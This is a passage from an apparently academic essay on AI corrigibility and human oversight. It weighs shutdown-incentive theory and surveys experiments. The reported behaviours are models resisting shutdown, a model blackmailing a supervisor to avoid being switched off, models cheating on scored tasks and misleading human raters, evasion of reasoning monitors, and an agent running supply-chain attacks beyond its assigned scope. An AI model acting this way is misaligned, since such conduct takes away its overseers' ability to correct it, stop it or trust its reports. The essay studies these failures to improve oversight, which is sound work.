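That assumption is doubtful once someone has asked the agent to shut down. Thorstad's dog prefers eating something disgusting to not eating it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to keep running but still prefer to stop when asked. The request is evidence that continuing could be dangerous, and an agent that cares about human preferences has another reason to comply.

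I find Thorstad's objection convincing against the idea that every capable agent will resist shutdown, but it doesn't apply to the drone. The drone's score includes nothing about the operator's wishes, and a refusal gives it no information about how to earn points. The objection works only for agents that have acquired some regard for requests, so a designer still has to make sure that an agent acquires it.

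### Learning that ignores interruptions

One remedy is to train the system so that overrides never count as a loss. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that some standard reinforcement learning algorithms ignore interruptions while others adapt to them. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this to any setting where the action carried out can differ from the one the system chose.

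The difference comes from how an algorithm estimates future reward. Q-learning keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each situation. After an action, it updates that action's estimate using the reward plus the estimated value of the best action available next. Suppose the operator changes "strike" to "hold". Q-learning assigns the resulting reward of zero to "hold", the action carried out, so its estimate for "strike" stays at 10. It also values later situations as though every strike will go ahead, so its estimates show no gain from destroying the tower.

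Another algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the next action the system takes instead of the best one. It has two versions when an operator can override actions. Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the system's own policy would choose, so, like Q-learning, it ignores overrides. Empirical Sarsa uses the action carried out, so its estimates include the operator's future refusals and are higher for a situation without a tower than for one with a tower. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward, so overrides fully affect which policies are favoured.

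Langlois and Everitt tested all four on a small problem. The system chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real, and 10 percent of the time it gets the other one. Completing the task honestly gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 for real. Exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1 in simulation and 3 for real. Before the real task, a supervisor simulates what the system would do. If the simulated system exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the system gets a reward of −3.

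They also used two grid worlds. In one, the system can disable an off switch on the way to its destination. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. The average rewards in the table follow from the payoffs above.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | For real | Average reward | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
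| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

An honest system that chose the real task would average 1.8. Evolution strategies did better by producing a policy that behaves well in the supervisor's simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Q-learning got the worst average because the supervisor kept catching it. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's result may still be preferable, since the supervisor can see that the reward has a flaw.

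The whisky column shows the drawback of ignoring overrides. These algorithms treat whisky that scrambles their later moves the same way as a supervisor who changes those moves, so the two that leave the off switch alone also fail to avoid damaging themselves.

Engineers can sometimes separate the two cases by choosing which action to log. If they log the move the system chose before the whisky scrambled it, Q-learning treats the whisky's effects as part of the world and learns to avoid it. Logging the same way could remove the operator's protection. If the engineers log each refusal as "requested a strike, earned nothing", Q-learning would value a request at 6 points with the tower standing and 10 without it, so it would learn to destroy the tower.

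The guarantees also require the system to try every action in every situation infinitely often, which an operator who blocks some actions may prevent. A system that ignores interruptions also doesn't learn from them, so the drone would keep proposing the same wrong strikes. Its safety would depend on the operator catching them indefinitely.

### Paying the system for being overridden

Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong wanted more than this in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. In Thorstad's summary, a corrigible system should tolerate or help with attempts to correct it or turn it off, and should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

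An approach called utility indifference compensates the system for whatever it loses when the operator overrides it. For example, the drone could receive 10 points for each strike the operator forbids. Its score would then be 6 + 4 = 10 per decision with the operator and 10 without, so it would gain nothing by destroying the tower.

The compensation has to be exactly right. If the operator refuses 40 percent of strikes and the drone gets 9 points per refusal, the operator lowers its score by 0.4 points per decision, and the drone again has a reason to attack the tower. With 11 points, the operator raises the score by 0.4 points per decision, and the drone can gain more by proposing strikes that the operator is sure to forbid. The right number is easy to find here because every strike is worth 10 points. In a more complicated job, the designer would need a correct estimate of what the system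 would have earned in each situation, and, as Carey pointed out, any small side benefit of avoiding the override would still give the system a reason to avoid it.

Exact compensation also has problems. A drone that scores 10 with or without an operator has no reason to repair a broken radio or, if it programs other drones, to make them obey the operator. It also has no reason to avoid proposing wrong strikes, since a refusal now scores as much as a strike. Indifference can remove the motive to resist an override, but the last two of Soares and colleagues' conditions require a motive to preserve the operator's control.

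### Incomplete preferences

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a remedy designed to be less fragile, which is to train agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. For example, an agent could prefer a two-step run with five paperclips to a two-step run with four, but have no preference between either of them and a three-step run.

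This lack of preference is what philosophers call a preferential gap, and it differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two holidays will prefer one of them once it includes a free breakfast, but someone with a preferential gap may still have no preference. Small errors in the reward therefore matter less than they do for utility indifference. Clark notes that such an agent falls outside the argument of *The Veto Variable*, which assumes that the agent can rank all outcomes on a single scale.

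In Thornley's main example, an agent cares only about making paperclips and sees that people want to shut it down. If it allows this, it makes one paperclip now, then has a 90 percent chance of being shut down and a 10 percent chance of making two more. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 90 percent chance of making two later. Allowing shutdown yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips on average and resisting yields 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an agent that maximises expected paperclips resists.

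Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of time before shutdown. If shutdown comes early, allowing it yields one paperclip and resisting it none. If shutdown comes late, allowing it yields three and resisting it two. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the agent allows it. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent never gives up anything of value just to change how likely each length is. Similarly, someone with no preference among ice cream flavours won't bribe the shopkeeper to bias the wheel that picks one.

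Reasoning of this kind can go badly wrong. Suppose a man asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you return to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you will wish you had kept the money. You should still pay, because paying makes the smashed windscreen less likely. Thornley answers that you prefer an intact windscreen to a smashed one, whereas the agent has no preference for a longer run over a shorter one.

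Thorstad thinks that training agents to be neutral about how long they run gives up too much, because people often want an agent to keep running. In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which would let it collect an extra coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a neutral agent chooses at random, however many coins the longer run would offer. Cullen and colleagues trained neutral agents that scored almost perfectly for usefulness, but their measure compared each run only with the best run of the same length. They acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

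Thornley shows that the agent can still make long-term investments. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now or $3 at the next step, with a 1 percent chance of shutdown in between. Comparing the two options separately for each possible run length doesn't settle the choice, because the immediate dollar is better if shutdown comes early and the investment is better if it comes late. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, under which the agent adds up each option's value across the possible run lengths and ignores how likely each length is. The investment totals $3 ($0 plus $3) and the immediate dollar totals $2 ($1 plus $1), so the agent invests. Thorstad's objection still applies to tasks where the agent ought to extend its own run, such as by recharging its battery before a long delivery.

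Thornley also discusses cases in which the agent might resist shutdown. It could build a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because that happens to be the best site, so Thornley proposes installing several independent ways to shut it down. A more worrying agent treats surviving after resistance as evidence of its own power, and so expects to make ten paperclips if it resists and keeps running. Comparing length by length again doesn't settle the choice. If paperclips count equally at every length, the stronger rule favours resisting by 10 to 4.

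Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. In the revised example, resisting raises its chance of carrying on only from 10 percent to 10.01 percent. This is reassuring only if effective resistance takes a lot of effort, but destroying a tower might take a single missile.

A larger limitation for human oversight is that the proposal addresses only when a run ends. When an operator forbids a strike, the drone keeps running. Among missions of equal length, it still scores 10 per decision without an operator and 6 with one. Incomplete preferences could therefore make the drone accept being switched off but still leave it with a reason to destroy the tower during the mission.

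### Putting oversight in the objective

A designer can also reward the system for being supervised. Suppose the drone gets 5 points for each decision made while the operator's link is working. It then scores 6 + 5 = 11 with the operator and 10 without, so it does better by protecting the tower. But the bonus fails when the operator has the most reason to object. If a difficult mission leads the operator to forbid 70 percent of strikes, the drone scores 3 + 5 = 8 with the operator and still 10 without.

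A bonus above 10 points would outweigh the points lost even to an operator who forbids everything. The drone would then earn more from having decisions supervised than from hitting targets, and could raise its score by inventing trivial decisions. The bonus would also reward a working radio, which is easy to measure, rather than an operator who understands what the drone is about to do.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes an off-switch-style game in which the human sends a message containing a preferred action and an instruction about shutdown. The machine's objective is still to satisfy human preferences. The paper requires that the machine never cause its own shutdown when the human wants it to continue, and that preferences about results and preferences about shutdown be independent.

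Under the non-Archimedean utilities in the title, no amount of one good can make up for a loss of another. If the operator's control has this priority over strikes, the designer doesn't need to find the right bonus. But an absolute priority on keeping the link working would require the drone to give up every strike if doing so reduced the risk of radio failure by one in a million. A designer could limit the priority to deliberately blocking an instruction, but would then have to define "deliberately" for a machine.

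Putting oversight in the objective also doesn't remove the problem Garber and colleagues raised: a machine may bypass its operator to maximise a payoff that leaves out part of what she wants.

### Whether trained systems pursue their reward

This arithmetic shows what would raise a system's score, but a trained system does not necessarily do what would raise it most. During training, the reward determines which behaviours the algorithm strengthens, and the resulting habits may no longer track the reward in a new situation. Clark cites this caution from Alexander Turner, who has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, although he was also the lead author of well-known theorems about why optimal policies seek power.

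Langlois and Everitt tested Q-learning on a problem where a policy could earn 2.7. In all 100 training runs, it settled on a policy that earned −2.6. Someone who knew only the reward would have predicted the wrong behaviour. In the drone example, the −4 in the table shows that the designers have written a dangerous score. Whether training on that score produces a drone that attacks towers depends on the algorithm and on whether the drone discovers during training that attacking one raises its score.

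Turner's theorems show that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what happens under most possible goals reveals little about how a particular agent will behave, since training doesn't pick goals at random.

Krakovna and Kramar tried in 2023 to account for training. They assumed that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the situations it met during training. They then considered a new situation, where the system can either shut down or move to a state that it can keep returning to. For every reward function that favours shutdown, swapping two of its values produces another that favours staying on, provided the system gives enough weight to future rewards. Since both functions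 fit the training equally well, the probability of shutdown is at most 50%. Adding more states that the system can keep returning to makes shutdown less likely.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one, because it has learned something about theft. It could learn something similar about requests to stop. I think Thorstad is right that counting reward functions is a poor guide to what a system will do. But learning general lessons can also be bad for the operator, since a system that has earned most of its reward by getting around obstacles may treat a refusal as another obstacle.

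## Experiments on AI systems that could avoid a supervisor

The calculation for the drone shows which behaviour would raise its score, but only an experiment can show whether a trained system behaves that way. Researchers have run such experiments since at least 2017, first on simulated robots and small grid games and later on language models. The recent results are harder to interpret because a language model has to interpret its instructions and may treat the situation as a test.

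### Two early cases

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to choose between pairs of short clips of AI systems' behaviour, then trained the systems on those choices. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the systems did, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a complex new behaviour.

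In this work, one simulated gripper that was supposed to grasp a ball learned a movement that looked like a grasp to the people rating it, without holding the ball. It didn't need any concept of a rater to learn this, because training strengthened whatever movements people approved. This example is an anecdote without a comparison condition, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how often.

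*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) measured similar failures more systematically. Each of its small grid games has a visible reward, which the system learns from, and a hidden score that also reflects what the designers wanted. A system with a high reward but a low hidden score has learned to earn reward in a way the designers didn't want.

In the off-switch game, the system loses a point per step and earns 50 for reaching a goal. The direct route crosses a tile with a 50% chance of freezing the system until the episode ends at step 100. A detour passes a button that disables this interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the game and lists the direct route as 8 steps and the detour as 12. The direct route earns either 42 or −100, an average of −29, while the detour always earns 38. The designers wanted the system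 to take the direct route and accept the interruptions.

Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which learns from the actions its own policy takes, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory of interruption predicts, but only because the researchers changed their software to log the action carried out rather than the one Rainbow chose.

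In the absent-supervisor game, the system loses 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present, and nothing otherwise. The supervisor is present half the time, and the system can see whether the supervisor is there. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns 47 points and the safe path earns 41. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent.

This was the best policy under the visible reward, and Leike and colleagues expected it, since neither algorithm had a mechanism to avoid it. *Parenting* (2019) instead used human input as the training signal in a version of the same game. The system received feedback only while the supervisor was present, so it gained nothing from the supervisor's absence. When the researchers removed the supervisor, the system kept to the best path in 96 of 100 trials and ran into a wall in the other four. The comparison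 suggests that the first two algorithms took the shortcut because their training had rewarded them for it.

### Training on human approval

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the language model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. The gripper's failure could recur because a wrong answer that looks right to a rater is rewarded as much as a correct one.

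Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks where they could check the truth independently. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 computer science and electronic engineering students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgments.

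The researchers tried two rewards for the question task, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. They had too few human ratings of programs to do the same for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because judges in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

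| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved the models' outputs more often, although the models' correctness barely changed. With the first reward, the judges ended up less accurate than a coin toss. In the review formula, the catch rate for wrong programs fell from about 70 to 52 percent. With the earlier illustrative numbers (p = 0.4 and L = 10), that fall alone reduces what review adds by 0.73 per proposal, compared with the 4 that a perfect reviewer would add.

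Programs written after training were harder to read, and even incorrect ones tended to pass the judges' tests. Between 71 and 90 percent of judges, depending on the reward, made more errors on these programs than on earlier ones, so the decline didn't come from a few people. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, since judges spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

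For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead. Its answers improved, and it misled people far less often when it was wrong. The other model therefore became misleading because its reward shared the judges' weaknesses, not because of reinforcement learning as such.

The models were small by current standards, at about seven billion parameters, and an expert with more time might have caught more errors. But three minutes per item is a fairly realistic limit for a reviewer in a busy office. The study also casts doubt on treating oversight as an independent safeguard, because training a system on the approval of people like its future reviewers can itself lower h.

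Automatic detection didn't make up for the judges' lost accuracy. Wen and colleagues tested a method for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It separated flawed from sound programs almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models that had become misleading by accident.

### Shutdown tests

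A shutdown request directly tests whether a system accepts its operator's authority. According to Thorstad, the most comprehensive experiment of this kind is reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, each model received a notice that using the command again would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

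OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when the prompt added that they should comply even if it interfered with their task. Its rate fell to 2 percent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

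Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that ambiguous instructions explain much of this behaviour. The models had instructions to solve the problems and to accept shutdown, but none on which took priority. They rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through each version 1,000 times. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting the model as compliant only if its next action was to run the shutdown command.

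| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was facing | Complied |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice without any warning | 7% |
| Advance warning that a notice may come and that it must comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown comes first, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original wording, but the request comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The clearer wording also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. Part of its effect came from explaining how to comply. Gemini sometimes treated an order to allow shutdown as an order to do nothing, which counted as a failure under the strict measure.

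The last row is the best evidence against a general drive to survive. A model that valued its own continuation should resist even with no work left to do, but Gemini never did in 1,000 runs. By the 3/q rule, this makes a true resistance rate above about 0.3 percent unlikely, though only for that wording and that task.

Gemini's reasoning also suggests uncertainty about whether the shutdown was real. It included the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle in 33 percent of the noncompliant runs without a warning, and in 89 percent of the smaller number of noncompliant runs with one. If the notice were part of the puzzle, looking for a way around it might be reasonable.

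Palisade's researchers agree that something like a drive to finish the task explains most of the resistance. They still dispute that clear wording removes it entirely, and the 2 percent resistance that remained in Grok 4 supports them. The larger disagreement is over what such a drive implies. Nanda is much less worried by a model that resists shutdown to finish an assigned task, because whoever assigned the task can add a sentence that gives shutdown priority. The opposing argument is that theorists always expected resistance to come from the task rather than from a desire to survive.

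Both arguments have force, but an operator can add the clarifying sentence only after thinking of the problem. Few people who ask for help with arithmetic would specify that the system should allow itself to be shut down even if the problems are unfinished. However, an unexplained threat of shutdown during easy maths problems isn't typical of ordinary use.

Thorstad adds that nothing harmful depended on the outcome, that the experiment used a single task, and that stubborn resistance occurred mostly in Grok 4. He thinks most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

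*ShutdownMod* (2026) partly addresses the complaint about a single task. Its researchers inserted shutdown requests into agents' work on two programming benchmarks and into 50 recorded sessions of real developer work. The models had explicit instructions to shut down and could check a signature on the request. Four of the seven models ignored at most 1.1 percent of requests on either benchmark. In the developer sessions, Qwen ignored 6.1 percent of requests, Kimi 1.8 percent, DeepSeek 1.7 percent and the other four models none.

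These rates are far below Palisade's original ones, so the maths test probably exaggerates how often models resist during ordinary work. They still matter to someone running many agents, because at 1.1 percent, an order to stop a hundred agents would leave about one working. Some models carried on even after verifying the signature, so doubts about who sent the request can't explain every failure. A monitor that checked only for explicit refusals and deferrals would have missed most of the non-compliance on the benchmarks.

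An experiment by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic fits the task-completion explanation less well. As Thorstad recounts it, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5pm and that he was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

In a later variation, the researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement system had the same goals. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that self-preservation was critical, while others doubted the assurances about the replacement. Lynch and colleagues suspected a mix of self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the scenario. Removing the conflict with a task ended resistance in the maths test but not here, so task completion can't be the whole explanation. A scenario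 that includes both a threat and a secret the model can use to counter that threat may also prompt the model to act out the plot.

### Cheating on scored tasks

Work that looks right but isn't also affects the tests people use to decide how much supervision a model needs. METR (2026), a research organisation, encountered this problem when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

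METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or answers instead of solving the problem. The estimate of its ability depended mostly on how METR treated these attempts:

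| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from whether someone noticed the cheating and how they scored it. A company that relied on the raw scores could conclude that the model was ready to work unsupervised for weeks, even though part of the score came from cheating that a supervisor is supposed to catch.

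The result fits the gaming explanation better than any of the shutdown tests do, because the model cheated to improve a score and faced no threat. But METR thinks the exact wording of the tasks and prompts can influence how often a model cheats. It compared GPT-5.6 Sol with other models, not with a version of it trained on a different reward, so it couldn't isolate the cause as Wen and colleagues did.

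METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so visible. If OpenAI and its testers could catch cheating and attempts to conceal it, they would probably notice something worse. METR would be more worried by a future model that appeared to behave much better, because it might have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of cheating is therefore ambiguous, and a developer cannot use it to prove success.

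### Acting outside the permitted scope

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used a simulation to test whether models stay within the limits of an assignment. It published the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. AISI disclosed that agents in another of its evaluations had acted against real people and organisations in July.

The models had to run a security test on a defined set of targets. AISI measured how often they instead completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other systems rely on, against simulated targets outside that set. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2 percent of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the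 figures describe how the models behave without them, not what customers would see.

AISI then tightened the wording of the assignment to permit attacks only on a list of local systems. GPT-6 Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets in a few runs, Help Net Security reports, so unclear wording can't explain all of its behaviour. The model justified attacks as harmless or not forbidden, according to *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, a report by the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. The model also received a summary of earlier failed attempts before proposing an attack, so the test may overstate how often the behaviour would arise at the start of a job.

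GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. In the Oversight Game, asking made the system safe because a simulated human was there to correct the risky step. Here the request added no protection because no human was involved.

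The increase from one model to the next also partly reflects skill. A model completes an attack only if it attempts one and succeeds, so the zero for GPT-5.5 could reflect restraint or inability. A later AISI test, which assigned models to break into a simulated company network, shows how quickly ability has changed. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Because breaking in was the assigned goal, the test provides no evidence about whether the newer model respects limits, but it suggests that those limits now depend more on the model's willingness to observe them.

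OpenAI reports that in its own evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because a model can commit fewer violations overall and still commit one kind much more often. The rarer, more serious kind may matter more to a human supervisor than the overall rate.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, since the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation. A model might attack more freely if it believes no one can get hurt, or behave better if it expects someone to read the transcript.

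### Telling the explanations apart

Gaming the score, misreading the instructions and a learned preference for continuing can all produce the same act, such as ignoring a shutdown notice. They call for different remedies. A developer would need to fix the reward in the first case, the prompt in the second, and in the third something that training has already built into the model. They also predict different responses to changes in the experiment:

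| Change to a shutdown test | Gaming the score | Misread instructions | Preference for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say clearly that shutdown comes first | Still resists | Complies | Still resists |
| Send the request after the task is finished | Complies | Complies | Still resists |
| Stop the task but leave the model running | Still resists | Still resists | Complies |

These predictions are for pure cases, and a real model could have a mixture of motives or a weak preference that a firm instruction outweighs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda made the first two changes, and Gemini complied both times. This is strong evidence against a robust preference for continuing in their setting, but it doesn't show whether Gemini had misread its instructions or had a habit of maximising its results that a clear order overrode.

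An experimenter could separate those two by checking the model's understanding. Before the notice arrives, the experimenter would ask some copies of the model what they should do if it comes, and leave other copies alone in case the question itself changes their behaviour. If the first group reliably answers that they should stop, and the second group carries on, misunderstanding is an unlikely cause. *ShutdownMod*'s signature check partly tests understanding, by establishing whether the model knew that a request was genuine.

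Testing whether the reward causes a model to resist shutdown would require a separate comparison, like the one Wen and colleagues made with a model trained on true correctness. Developers would train two copies of a model on the same tasks. One would earn credit only for finished work, and the other would also earn full credit for any run that it stopped on request. If only the first copy resisted shutdown on new tasks, the reward for finished work would be the cause. Telling a model that it will get full credit for stopping wouldn't isolate the effect of the reward, because that also clarifies its instructions.

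A preference for continuing to run might also arise from training that has nothing to do with shutdown. To look for this, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts pleading, bargaining and asking for backups as resistance, along with refusing, and lists 32 forbidden keywords, such as "off switch" and "survival". If a model trained on text without any of those words still resisted, it couldn't have copied the behaviour from explicit examples. But the definition is so broad that a model counts as resisting if it says it would rather continue and then shuts down on request, even though its operator has lost nothing.

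Reading a model's written reasoning can help with all of these comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. Such reasoning would suggest that the model is gaming the score. But written reasoning is weaker evidence if a model can leave out its real considerations. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade monitors of their reasoning in adversarial tests, mostly when researchers told them to.

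Any of these designs would be more convincing if they were set in ordinary work, as in *ShutdownMod*'s recorded sessions, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently. They would also need enough runs of every version to detect failures as rare as Grok 4's remaining 2 percent.

Outside researchers can vary the wording and timing, but usually only the developer can retrain a frontier model on a different reward. METR sees a similar limit in its own work. It thinks no ordinary test before release can establish whether training is making a model better behaved or only better at evading its monitors, because finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

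## Experiments on people who supervise algorithms

In a study by Wen and colleagues, judges approved nearly half of the wrong programs they saw from a model trained to win approval. People also let errors through when no system has learned to mislead them, and psychologists were explaining why long before language models existed. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers who consider the operator unreliable automate what they can, then leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate.

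### Bainbridge's predictions

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants where automatic controls handle normal operation and a person takes over when something goes wrong. She predicted that operators lose skill without practice, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's objection to Kahneman rests on this prediction. Someone who used to control a plant by hand but now only watches it may perform like a beginner when they take over, and overcorrect. They may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy adjustment.

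The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge cites earlier experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

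Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge a computer's decisions. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operators, they have little basis for telling when it is wrong.

An hour-long experiment can test the claims about monitoring and judgement. Skills take much longer to fade, so evidence on skill loss has to come from workplaces, such as hospitals where clinicians use AI every day.

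### Errors of omission and commission

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes the classic experiment on automation bias, which she ran with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a point on the map. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended which button to press. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid was sometimes wrong.

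The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six, it didn't alert students to a problem, and those who missed the problem as a result made an error of omission. On the other six, it gave a wrong instruction, and students who followed it made an error of commission.

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). Students also followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions. One student followed none of them, and 23 percent followed all six.

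Tiredness doesn't explain the missed events, because both groups worked for the same length of time. Neither does excessive faith in the aid's accuracy, because the students thought on average that it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent.

Even so, the aid improved the students' overall performance:

| Type of event | Number of events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
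|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Some of these averages are calculated by subtraction from the ones Skitka reports. Students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow, so their 6.0 does not reflect skill.

The table shows that the aid alone would have been right on 88 of every 100 events, so the students' supervision added less than one correct response per hundred. In terms of the review formula, the students caught at most 47 percent of the aid's failures but got about 6 percent of the other events wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out because the other events were much more common. If each failure of the aid had done ten times as much harm as an ordinary slip, the same supervision would have been clearly worthwhile.

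Professionals make these errors as well. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose one. In a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, airline pilots tended to "remember" seeing the signs they would have expected, even when those signs had been absent.

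Automation bias could arise because people see contrary evidence and dismiss it, or because they never look. Skitka tested this with written scenarios that presented a computer's advice and another source of evidence side by side and stated how reliable each was. In one, a nuclear plant's computer recommends an emergency shutdown while the gauges show nothing wrong. Across three settings, people showed no general preference for the computer, which suggests that people in the simulator had failed to look. The choices were hypothetical, but the results imply that showing reviewers contrary evidence could help more than telling them to search for it.

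### The right to adjust a recommendation

An attentive reviewer can still make a system less accurate. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American high school students ranked on a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as the family's economic status and how many of the student's friends were not going to college. They could choose a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers selected recommendations that differed by at most two percentile points and told participants that the two sources were equally accurate on average.

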